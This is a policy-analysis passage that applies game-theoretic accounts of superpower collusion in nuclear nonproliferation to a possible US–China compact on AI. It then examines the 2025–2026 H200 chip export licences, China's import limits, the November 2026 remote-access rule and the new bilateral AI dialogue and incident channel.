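Neither the treaty nor the suppliers' club explains why each superpower held back its own friends when it could have armed them. Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, answer this with a game-theoretic model, in which each player's best choice depends on what the others do. The players are the two superpowers and the many states without nuclear weapons. Each superpower can let its friends acquire the bomb or join in preventing anyone else from getting it, and the other states can comply or try to arm. The argument runs as follows:

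1. Each superpower would gain if its own friends had nuclear weapons and its rival's friends didn't.
2. If one superpower lets its friends arm, the other will do the same for its own.
3. The two blocs then end up roughly level, but both superpowers have lost influence over allies that no longer need their protection. Both are worse off than if nobody else had armed.
4. Neither can prevent this alone. A superpower that restrained its allies by itself would bear the whole cost, and its rival could exploit its restraint by arming clients.
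5. They therefore have to collude, each restraining its own side and both putting pressure on any state that tries to get the bomb.
6. Coercion is expensive, so the superpowers can afford it only against a few states. Most of the others have to comply willingly.
7. Most do, because they prefer a world with few nuclear powers to one with many. But they need to be confident that their neighbours won't arm either, and coercing the few holdouts gives them that confidence.

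Before Coe and Vaynman's work, scholars had mostly described the NPT either as a cartel that the strong imposed on the weak or as a "grand bargain" that benefited everyone. Their model combines the two views, because the bargain would unravel without enforcement by the superpowers, who couldn't sustain that enforcement without the bargain. Coe and Vaynman call the arrangement collusion because the superpowers reached it privately, sometimes disguised it, and acted at the expense of certain other states.

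President John F. Kennedy feared that Israel's reactor might lead Egypt to ask the Soviet Union for help with nuclear weapons. Coe and Vaynman argue that experience with nuclear-armed allies then changed the American and Soviet governments' calculations. France became a more difficult ally for the United States once it had the bomb, and so did China for the Soviet Union.

Coe and Vaynman test the model on the history of the treaty's negotiation and enforcement, and on data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply. Both superpowers pressed reluctant states to accept the treaty, responded to suspicious nuclear activity and refused to help states that wanted the bomb. After the mid-1960s the United States opposed nuclear weapons for every other state, including some that never tried to build them. They conclude that the regime substantially reduced the number of nuclear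 states, which earlier studies had doubted. The evidence that the superpowers coordinated is strong, but the evidence about their motive is weaker, since governments that only feared nuclear war would have done many of the same things.

### What the critics dispute

Miller thinks Coe and Vaynman misidentify what triggered the treaty. He argues that France's bomb didn't lead to it, since Kennedy later offered France missiles and the US government kept the Multilateral Force under consideration until China's test. Coe replies that American policy had begun to change in 1961, after France's test and well before China's. That year, for example, the Kennedy administration began discouraging its allies from getting nuclear weapons. The difference matters little for the argument about a compact on AI, because in either version fear of what other countries would do with the technology brought the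 rivals together.

The historian Leopoldo Nuti raises a more damaging objection in the H-Diplo reviews. As long as the Soviet Union could not strike American territory, the United States could share nuclear weapons with its allies at little risk. Once the Soviet Union could, an ally's weapons might draw the United States into a war that would destroy American cities. Nuti concludes that parity and mutual vulnerability forced the superpowers to stabilise Europe, and that nonproliferation was partly a by-product. If he is right, rivals reach an agreement only after both feel equally exposed. The United States has a large lead in AI computing capacity, so it may not feel that way yet.

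Nuti also objects that the model sorts countries into nuclear and non-nuclear, when many stayed in between by keeping the means to build a bomb quickly. Roehrlich asks how the founding of the IAEA and the partial test ban treaty of 1963 fit a theory in which the superpowers preferred to arm their clients until well into the 1960s. Julia Macdonald finds the model persuasive but notes that it describes a world with two superpowers. She asks whether China would collude with the United States as the Soviet Union did.

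### Treaty terms, side payments and punishment

Coe and Vaynman explain why the superpowers worked together. Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, assumes this cooperation and asks how they got other states to comply. He treats the nuclear powers as a single actor that compensates other states for giving up a right.

His model starts with two neighbours in an arms race. Let *z* measure how intense their rivalry is and *c* the cost of building the bomb. If only one neighbour arms, it gains *z* − *c* and the other loses *z*. If both arm, each loses *c*, and if neither does, each gets zero. The nuclear powers offer a reward *a* for joining the treaty and threaten a sanction *d* for staying out. A state with an unarmed neighbour gets *a* by joining and *z* − *c* − *d* by refusing and arming. It joins if

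*a* + *d* ≥ *z* − *c*.

The condition turns out to be the same if the neighbour arms. The more intense the rivalry, the more the nuclear powers have to pay or threaten. (A separate penalty deters members from joining and then cheating.)

Offering every state the same benefit would be simple but wasteful. Suppose eight states will each join a treaty for a benefit worth 1, a ninth wants 4 and a tenth wants 20. To satisfy all ten with a uniform offer, the nuclear powers would have to provide benefits worth 200. If they instead gave each member a benefit worth 1, added 3 for the ninth state and offered the tenth nothing, they would provide only 12, but they would have to deal with a holdout.

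Verdier finds this pattern in the history of the treaty. Mexico, Peru, Senegal and others had little use for a bomb and ratified quickly. Countries with more reason to want one received something extra, usually a promise of military protection. The Carnegie Endowment notes that each superpower was the patron of many non-nuclear states, which could do without the bomb if they were certain of that protection. When South Korea tried to buy a reprocessing plant from France, the US government threatened to cut off fuel and equipment for a reactor under construction and promised to keep its troops in the country. Israel, India and Pakistan never signed, and North Korea joined and later withdrew. The treaty's sponsors threatened to deny nuclear material and technology, even for peaceful use, to states outside the treaty.

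The United States and the Soviet Union could make this threat because, until 1977, they were practically the only suppliers of nuclear fuel. The treaty let countries that hadn't joined import equipment if they accepted inspections of just the plant that used it. The two suppliers closed this loophole by demanding inspections of all the buyer's nuclear facilities.

Civilian nuclear aid was probably a weaker incentive to join the treaty than Verdier assumes. Jane Vaynman, reviewing research by Dane Swango in the 2015 forum, points out that the United States already offered such aid before the treaty and could go on giving it to countries that didn't join. The protection and threats that each superpower directed at its own allies probably did more to get them to sign.

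### A repeated game

No court could enforce the arrangement, so each superpower would keep to it only if it judged that doing so was in its interest. A simple repeated game shows when that is the case. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates, and the game is not Coe and Vaynman's own model.

Suppose two leaders each earn 10 a year while both withhold a technology from outsiders. If one leader starts supplying outsiders, it earns 14 that year from sales and new clients. The other leader then finds out and starts supplying too, and from then on each earns 6 a year.

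The choice depends on how much a leader cares about the future. Economists express this as a discount factor, δ, between 0 and 1. At δ = 0.9, a gain of 10 next year is worth 9 today. Withholding for ever is worth 10/(1 − δ), and breaking the agreement is worth 14 + 6δ/(1 − δ). Withholding is at least as good if

δ ≥ (14 − 10)/(14 − 6) = 0.5.

If joint enforcement, such as inspections, sanctions and security guarantees, costs each leader 2 a year, withholding brings in only 8 a year. A leader who breaks the agreement stops paying for enforcement, so it still gets 14 in the first year and 6 a year after that. The threshold rises to (14 − 8)/(14 − 6) = 0.75, so the leaders have to be considerably more patient for the agreement to hold.

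The cost of enforcement depends on how many states resist. If each holdout costs each leader 0.1 a year, 20 holdouts cost it 2 a year. With 40, withholding access earns a leader no more than a free-for-all would, so even a very patient leader has no reason to continue. This is why Coe and Vaynman's superpowers need most countries to comply willingly.

Slow detection also makes an agreement harder to keep. If one leader can supply outsiders for two years before the other leader notices, it collects the payoff of 14 twice. This raises the threshold to about 0.71 without enforcement costs and 0.87 with them.

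### When breaking it paid

In the nuclear case, the answer is clearly yes to three of the four questions that distinguish a compact from similar arrangements. Both rivals were parties, the arrangement denied outsiders nuclear weapons, and inspectors checked compliance. It is less clear whether the arrangement held when one side could gain by breaking it.

In 1967 and 1968, India's criticism of the NPT irritated the Soviet government because the criticism might encourage West Germany to refuse to sign. But the Soviets kept quiet when India tested a bomb in 1974. By then they were less worried about West Germany, and a nuclear India could help balance China. The United States was just as flexible over Pakistan. After Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in 1979, it needed Pakistan's help, and Defense Secretary Harold Brown said of American objections to Pakistan's nuclear programme that "we will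 now set that aside for the time being".

In both cases a superpower deliberately ignored a useful country's efforts to acquire nuclear weapons. Neither superpower resumed giving the bomb to its own allies, which would have been a much more serious breach. They kept to the agreement on supply but did not enforce it on other countries whenever another goal mattered more.

The later decline of this cooperation fits Gheorghe's view that rivalry weakens cartels. Gibbons (2021) describes a 2012 meeting at which Russia attacked an IAEA plan to make safeguards more efficient, although it had supported the plan earlier and the new rules would not have applied to Russia. Petrovics (2026), in *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, reports that Russia took a leading part in the agreement to limit Iran's nuclear programme, from which the United States withdrew in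 2018. After invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia came to rely on arms from Iran and North Korea and turned against American efforts to restrain those two countries. China had helped put pressure on North Korea but began calling for sanctions relief in 2018. Petrovics still thinks cooperation would serve all three powers, and points out that they reached many earlier agreements in periods of deep distrust.

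### How AI differs from nuclear technology

**Visible facilities.** Gheorghe identified the suppliers of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment and reprocessing plants. Large AI data centres are also hard to hide because they need huge buildings and a great deal of electricity. Smaller ones are easier to hide, and public sources reveal only a small part of world capacity. An outside observer also can't tell whether a data centre is training a frontier model or serving an online shop. The gas centrifuge, a machine for enriching uranium, posed a comparable problem. British officials in the 1960s feared that a country could run centrifuges secretly "in a garage or cellar", while their American colleagues underestimated the danger. A cartel that rationed only the largest AI sites would be fairly easy to monitor, but one that tried to cover all AI computing would face the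 long detection delays of the repeated game.

Companies own most AI computing capacity, but this may be only a modest difference from the nuclear case. Nuclear exporters also needed their governments' approval, which is why Gheorghe treats each country as a single supplier. Export licences give governments similar power over chips. Company profits still influence what governments approve. In 1975 West Germany agreed, mainly for commercial reasons, to sell Brazil reactors along with enrichment and reprocessing plants. Despite American pressure, it never formally cancelled the deal, though much of it was never completed. AI companies stand to lose a lot from rationing and have plenty of money to oppose it.

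Chips resemble enrichment plants in that a country without them must buy them or spend years learning to make them. Open-weight models are easier to copy, and nobody can recall them after release. This makes a cartel in models much harder to maintain than one in chips.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group could restrict enrichment and reprocessing while the reactor trade continued, so most countries gave up little that they wanted for peaceful purposes. AI has no similar dividing line, because the chips that could train a dangerous model also run hospital software and translation services. Giving up the bomb benefits a country if its neighbours do the same, but giving up advanced AI means losing economic growth whatever its neighbours do. Far fewer countries would comply willingly, which in Coe and Vaynman's model makes enforcement too burdensome to sustain.

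The civilian value of computing power also gives the leaders more to offer. Access to it would be a much better reward than the nuclear aid that countries could get anyway, and the threat of losing access would be a strong sanction, as the threat of losing nuclear fuel was before 1977. A compact that offered limited access on conditions is therefore easier to imagine than one that kept everybody out. Some proposed AI treaties follow the NPT in combining restrictions with shared benefits.

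**Speed of change.** The superpowers needed nearly four years after China's nuclear test to produce a treaty for others to sign, and several more to close the gap in it. At its recent rate of growth, world AI computing capacity would grow more than a hundredfold in four years. Rules that specify a type of chip or an amount of computing power would be out of date before most countries had ratified them. Fast change also weakens the incentive to keep an agreement. If a leader has a discount factor of 0.95 and sees a 25 percent chance each year that new technology will make the agreement worthless, its effective discount factor is 0.95 × 0.75, or about 0.71. In the repeated game, that is high enough to sustain withholding if enforcement doesn't reduce the leader's payoff, but not if enforcement reduces it by 2 a year.

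The supply of AI is also much less evenly divided than nuclear supply was. In Coe and Vaynman's account, the superpowers colluded because each could arm the states that the other refused. China cannot yet do the same with advanced chips, so the United States and its supply-chain partners can ration them without Chinese consent. The US government has little reason to make concessions for China's cooperation until Chinese chipmakers can serve the customers it turns away. But China is already a serious alternative supplier of models, and American restrictions alone would send customers to Chinese developers. The United States therefore needs an agreement with China more for models than for chips, although an agreement on models would be harder to enforce because they are easy to copy.

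## US chip sales to China, 2022–2026

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. In December 2025, after trade negotiations with Beijing, President Donald Trump offered to sell China a more powerful chip than any it could legally buy before. If two governments meant to divide the world's computing power between them, they might well start with a trade like this.

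### From ban to fee

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that issues export licences, imposed the first controls, which cut China off from high-end AI chips such as Nvidia's A100. Becher writes in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that the controls were meant to keep such processing power from the Chinese military and surveillance agencies. They covered only chips above set performance limits, so Nvidia could keep selling to China by designing slower ones. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed part of this gap by changing the limits to cover more chips. Nvidia responded by designing another chip, the H20, to meet the new limits. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said that American firms "can, will and should sell AI chips" of the permitted kind.

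The H20 is useful mainly for inference, which means running finished models. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 Cairo Review essay that opposes the export controls altogether, reports that some officials began to see the chip as the last gap in the controls as AI products came to need more inference. The Trump administration halted H20 sales in April 2025. After lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, it allowed them again in July, along with sales of a comparable AMD chip. In August it announced that it would take 15 percent of the revenue from these sales.

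The fee is hard to defend as a security measure, because a payment to the US Treasury does not make a chip any less dangerous in Chinese hands. It makes more sense if the US government had come to see the chips as something to bargain with. Meanwhile, Chinese buyers had seen the US government ban a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with US rules, then allow it again three months later. The Chinese government warned its companies not to buy American chips.

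Trump made a much bigger concession in December 2025, when he cleared the sale of Nvidia's H200. The formal rule followed on 15 January 2026. The H200 belongs to the Hopper generation, one behind the Blackwell chips that remain barred, and Chinese chips have yet to match it for training models.

### How an H200 licence works

Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security reviewed applications to export advanced computing chips to China under a "presumption of denial", which meant that it would normally refuse them. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review for some chips, though the government can still refuse any application.

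A chip qualifies if its total processing performance (TPP) is under 21,000 and it reads its memory at less than 6,500 gigabytes per second. TPP is roughly the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H200 performs about 1,980 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The TPP of Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, is about 36,000, which is over the limit.

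A sale then goes through these steps:

1. The exporter certifies that the sale will not delay any order from a customer in the United States or divert factory capacity from chips for American users.
2. It shows that total shipments of the product to China will stay at or below half the number shipped to US customers.
3. The Chinese buyer shows how it will secure the chips and screen the people who use them remotely. The exporter has to list remote users based in, or owned from, China, Russia, Iran and several other countries.
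4. BIS and other agencies review the application and check it against the rules on military users.
5. An independent American laboratory tests a sample from the shipment, in the United States, to confirm that the chips are what the exporter says they are.
6. The chips leave the United States for China.

TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the new policy covers only exports from the United States. Applications to ship the chips to China from anywhere else still face a presumption of denial, so they have to go through the United States first.

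The day before the licence rule took effect, Trump signed a proclamation putting a 25 percent duty on certain advanced chips imported into the United States (*Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products*, Federal Register, 2026). It exempts chips for American data centres, research, start-ups and most other domestic uses, so the duty falls mainly on chips bound for re-export. Importers can often reclaim duty on goods they re-export, but the proclamation rules this out. On a chip with an illustrative declared value of $24,000, the importer pays $6,000 and cannot reclaim it. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why the government collects the duty when the chips enter the country.

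The conditions are strict about American supply but rather weak on how the chips are used. A laboratory can measure a chip's speed before export, but after delivery BIS relies largely on the buyer's own screening to know who is using the chip and for what.

### From request to delivery

Licence applications are normally confidential. On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the export control law to publish figures for Nvidia and AMD. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) reports that companies had asked to sell China 3.4 million AI chips and that BIS had approved more than 879,000. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) gives the exact total as 879,868, or 26 percent of the request.

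Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reports approvals from December 2025 to May 2026, including 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, though some buyers were added only after BIS had approved their licences. The list mainly restricts Pentagon contracts and does not by itself bar a company from buying American chips. The committee also said that Nvidia had proposed using possible chip-smuggling fronts as intermediaries in some sales.

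The House records show approvals rather than deliveries, and carry the label "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the committee that very few H200s or equivalents had gone to mainland China or Hong Kong, and called the quantity "trivial" (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026).

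By then the main obstacle to sales was the Chinese government. In July officials in Beijing reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could apply for limited numbers of H200s, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total. The first deliveries followed in August under import licences that China, too, grants case by case. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), each company had to keep outside the mainland most of the chips that the United States allowed it to buy.

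In early November, about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were sitting in Hong Kong, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, AsiaOne, 2026). Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000.

| Stage | Number of chips | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Companies ask to sell (Nvidia and AMD) | 3.4 million | December 2025 to May 2026 |
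| BIS approves | 879,868 | December 2025 to May 2026 |
| Beijing reportedly prepared to admit (H200s) | fewer than 200,000 | July 2026 |
| Waiting in Hong Kong (H200s) | about 600,000 | early November 2026 |
| Received by each of several large buyers (H200s) | about 10,000 | early November 2026 |

If "several" means five, those buyers had about 50,000 chips between them, or 6 percent of what BIS had approved.

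The chips probably ended up in Hong Kong because a US export licence for China is valid there and no mainland import permit is needed. American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, while China treats it as a separate customs territory. The chips' owners cannot easily move them to a Chinese company's data centre in a country such as Malaysia, because BIS still presumes denial of licences for Chinese-owned companies abroad.

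Nvidia's reported sales are hard to reconcile with a stockpile of 600,000 chips. On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October. Nvidia had stopped shipping them and included none in its forecast for the next quarter. Kress gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). For 600,000 chips, $2.4 billion would be $4,000 each, but a year earlier an H200 in a Chinese server already cost more than $30,000. If Kessler was right in July, hardly any of the stockpile dates from before that quarter. So either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the chips as sold, or there are far fewer than 600,000. Nvidia's accounts deserve more trust than two anonymous sources, but on either figure only a small part of what BIS approved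 had reached the mainland.

### Why Beijing turns chips away

Admitting 600,000 H200s would add about 30 percent to China's AI computing power. Epoch AI's smuggling estimates imply that the country had the equivalent of some two million H100s at the end of 2025, and an H200 has about the same raw computing power as an H100. Chinese companies want H200s enough to pay smugglers' prices. By the end of October, the unofficial price of a server with eight H200s had passed 6 million yuan (around $900,000), roughly three times the price a year before. Sellers were asking more than 20 million yuan for Blackwell servers.

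Chinese officials worry about depending on American chips, and the H20 episode gave them good reason. A company that builds its data centres around Nvidia hardware needs replacements and upgrades for years, and the US government had just shown that it could cut off the supply at any time. The American side hopes that sales will create this dependence, which is one of its reasons for selling and a reason for China not to buy.

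The other motive is to protect Chinese chipmakers. Officials reportedly wanted the H200s they allowed in to be used for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, and told firms to prefer Chinese processors for inference. Inference is the faster-growing use, so this would reserve the larger future market for companies such as Huawei. China protected its makers of mobile-network equipment in a similar way.

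Chinese chip production is still small. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output is under 4 percent of Nvidia's, and Huawei depends on foreign memory. James reports that Chinese chips have nonetheless cornered the domestic market, which can happen even with weaker chips because the government excludes stronger competitors. This protection brings Huawei orders and experience, but it doesn't supply the memory Huawei lacks. Beijing is accepting some years of slower AI development in the hope of later independence, which may take longer than China's technology companies would like.

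Smuggling reduces the disadvantage of waiting. Epoch AI's middle estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents is more than ten times the 50,000 or so licensed chips in the example above. Since 2024, the Commerce and Justice Departments have been investigating Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore, as part of a wider inquiry into firms suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, five times Nvidia's licensed sales to China in the quarter to October. Some of those chips may have gone to China, but nobody has shown publicly how many.

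ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 cards, a weaker product that complies with US export limits, for a total of over $35 billion at list price. The order seems inconsistent with the view that the Chinese government is determined to do without American chips. Officials may object less to dependence on ordinary cards because Chinese firms could replace them sooner. They may also be holding out for something better than the H200, since showing that China can do without one chip would strengthen its position in asking for the next. Or they may not have ruled on the order yet.

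### Chips for rare earths

American negotiators had a reason besides money to sell chips to China, which had begun to withhold the rare earths used in motors and magnets. By May 2025, China's retaliation for US controls included bans on critical minerals and rare-earth products, and The Cairo Review predicted that carmakers would stop production lines as a result.

China's controls on magnet exports can stop a factory within weeks, once it runs out of magnets. US chip controls act more slowly because AI developers keep the chips they already have and fall behind gradually. This difference favours China in a short confrontation and helps explain why the US relaxed its controls despite its stronger position in computing.

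In September 2025 BIS extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by those already on it, which would have affected thousands of Chinese subsidiaries. In October China announced export restrictions on critical minerals. Under the truce that followed, the US suspended the ownership rule from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025), and China suspended its mineral restrictions until November 2026, according to JD Supra's *Presidential Action on Semiconductors and Critical Minerals Under Section 232*. Trump's decision on the H200 came within weeks of the truce.

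The governments have apparently extended the truce, which now runs to January 2027. Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to maintain it when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They also discussed cutting tariffs on about $30 billion of goods from each side, but made no breakthrough on chips or rare earths.

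Xi agreed to keep the truce even though Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s and the US government had tightened its chip rules three days before the meeting. This suggests that China's restraint on minerals did not depend on H200 sales, a concession that Beijing had mostly declined to use and evidently did not value much. The truce probably holds because each side can hurt the other again, with the chip sales as an extra incentive.

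A short truce is a fragile way to manage such threats. In a repeated game, if both players know which round is the last, neither has a reason to hold back in it. A January deadline does no harm as long as both governments expect another extension, but a government that begins to doubt this has reason to stockpile magnets or chips and to act first. Both are already trying to depend less on each other, through new mineral supply chains in the West and domestic chips in China, so each extension is likely to be worth less to them than the one before.

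### The restrictions of 16 November

The new American rule covers chip rentals. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had long required licences for chips going to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world, and its guidance in May repeated this (BIS, 2026). But Chinese developers could still rent chips that other companies owned in third countries.

*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains how the rule closes this route. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means a combined TPP above 12 million, or about 760 H200s at 15,800 each, which is a small cluster by the standards of frontier AI.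 BIS counts linked sites together, so operators cannot avoid the limit by dividing the work among them. The rule also applies when a data centre takes on Chinese customers after it has bought the chips. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

The rule took effect on 19 November, the day of the Shenzhen meeting. It also tightens checks on chip designs that foreign factories receive from little-known customers and adds licence requirements for five countries where Commerce sees a risk of diversion. It repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that the Trump administration had never enforced. None of the changes that Morrison Foerster lists withdraws the January policy on H200s. On paper, a Chinese company can therefore apply to own an H200 in Shenzhen, but its access to a thousand of them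 in Johor requires a separate licence.

This combination appears to result from an argument inside the administration more than from a strategy. The press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), unusually credits the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Earlier that month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had challenged Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in the White House Situation Room, according to *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026), which draws on CNN's reporting. Internal disagreement about what to sell makes the United States a poor partner for a long-term understanding with China, even if their summits are friendly.

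### The case for selling and the case against

Supporters of the sales argue that they keep Chinese developers tied to Nvidia's software, while a ban gives Huawei customers who would never have chosen it otherwise. The Cairo Review adds that the controls have cost the chip industry hundreds of billions of dollars without stopping Chinese companies from building advanced models, citing DeepSeek's releases of late 2024 and early 2025. Legal sales might also reduce smuggling, because buyers would prefer chips that come with a warranty.

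The dependence argument works only if the buyer does not see the risk of dependence or cannot avoid it. In 2026 it became clear that the Chinese government saw the risk. Offering to sell American chips cannot prevent Chinese substitution if Beijing limits imports to protect its own producers. Sales might have worked better in 2022, before the first ban gave those producers an opportunity to grow.

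The $2.4 billion in chip sales to China was about 2 percent of the $107.6 billion that Nvidia earned from data centres in the same quarter. The tariff on those chips raised at most about $600 million for the US government. A fully open market would be worth far more, since the 3.4 million chips in the applications would come to $85 billion at an illustrative $25,000 each. But chips were scarce in 2026, and Nvidia could have sold much of its production capacity to other buyers.

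Opponents' first concern is military use, since the same cluster can train a shopping assistant or a targeting system. The Cairo Review argues that the leading Chinese AI developers are civilian companies with few or no links to the armed forces. The Pentagon has listed Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu as having such links, but a listing is an allegation about a company and doesn't show how a particular chip is used. Neither side has much direct evidence. The opponents' stronger argument is that the licence conditions provide no way to detect military use.

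Critics of the sales also fear for the American lead, and the estimates support their concern. The approved chips would have added about 40 percent to the computing power China had at the end of 2025, if each matched an H100. The full request would have nearly tripled it. Jack Clark of Anthropic, a rival of DeepSeek, has said of DeepSeek that with unlimited computing power "they might become a closer competitor". Clark has an interest in the matter, but few people dispute that computing power is what Chinese developers most lack. For anyone whose main aim is to keep the lead, selling H200s in these quantities was a mistake, though Chinese import officials have so far prevented most of its effects.

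### A trade deal with two locks

Reuters describes the H200 licences as the product of an agreement that the US and Chinese governments negotiated, and a chip now needs permission from both to reach a data centre on the mainland. But each government issues permits for its own reasons and can stop at any time without consulting the other, so they do not control computing power jointly. BIS wrote its conditions partly to ensure that China's computing capabilities do not exceed those of the United States, while Chinese officials wrote theirs to become independent of American suppliers. Those aims conflict, and the two permit systems are alike only in reducing the number of chips that arrive.

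The deal harms some outsiders, although it was not aimed at them. Exporters must certify that Chinese orders will not delay supplies to customers in the United States, but they need not do so for customers in India or Kenya. Data centres in third countries will lose Chinese business under the November rule. These are side effects of a contest between the two powers. A compact would require them to agree on what India or Kenya may have, and neither the licences nor the truce covers that.

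Verification is also one-sided, since American laboratories test the chips and American agencies vet the buyers, while China cannot verify that the United States will keep supplying. Both sides departed from the deal within a year when it suited them. China kept out most of the chips that the United States had agreed to sell, and the United States cut off rented computing three days before a summit.

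The truce on minerals and blacklists comes closer to a compact, because each government's restraint depends on the other's. If China restored its mineral restrictions, the United States would have strong reason to bring back the ownership rule. But the truce limits the harm the two governments do to each other, and while it lasts it also helps outsiders, such as a Brazilian carmaker that needs magnets.

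## The US–China AI dialogue and incident channel

The chip licences and the trade truce cover goods. In 2026 the two governments also negotiated about AI, at meetings between Trump and Xi in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. They agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. If a compact is forming, there should be signs of it in these agreements, because both powers are parties to them and both have published what they agreed in Washington.

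### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The Biden administration and the Chinese government held a first round of official AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, six months after agreeing to them. The US sent technical experts, while China sent political and foreign-policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that Chinese officials seemed to see the talks as a way to steady the whole relationship, as earlier climate talks had been, while American officials wanted a specialised channel for managing risks. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), a report from the US government laboratory Sandia, calls the outcomes modest.

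In November 2024, President Joe Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the talks resumed in 2026, counts this as the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached. Both governments probably gave up little, since neither is known to have wanted a machine to make that decision. The understanding also allowed both armed forces to use AI in early-warning systems, which could mislead the humans who decide.

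The Geneva talks lapsed when Trump returned to office. According to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), a former official who had urged the incoming team to continue them found its view "far more laissez-faire". Then Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in Washington and Beijing, and they quietly discussed an emergency channel before the Beijing summit of 13–15 May.

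The official accounts of the summit included little of this. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* notes that neither government explicitly mentioned technology competition. On 19 May, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to the official site gov.cn.

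The first round took place in September, during trade consultations ahead of Xi's state visit to Washington. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026) describes the exchanges as candid and constructive, terms Chinese state media usually use for polite disagreement.

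### The two September texts

Xi's visit ended on 25 September. That night the White House published its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese government released its own list the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the short passages on AI from both documents in full.

| Point | White House | Chinese government |
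|---|---|---|
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | The same, with "AI" for "SI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | An agreement to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | The same, with "AI" for "SI" |

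The wording of the two official texts is so close that officials must have negotiated it together. The one obvious difference is the name for the technology. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", the Trump administration's new term for all AI, but the Chinese government wrote "AI" throughout.

Both governments committed to hold talks and set up a channel. Neither text defines an incident, sets a deadline for reporting one or provides for verification. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear what notice each side would give the other. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua, in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), lists the AI agreement seventh. It also lists a plan for the two militaries to sign a memorandum on crisis communication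 "as soon as possible". An accident with a military AI system could fall under either arrangement, and neither government has said which would apply.

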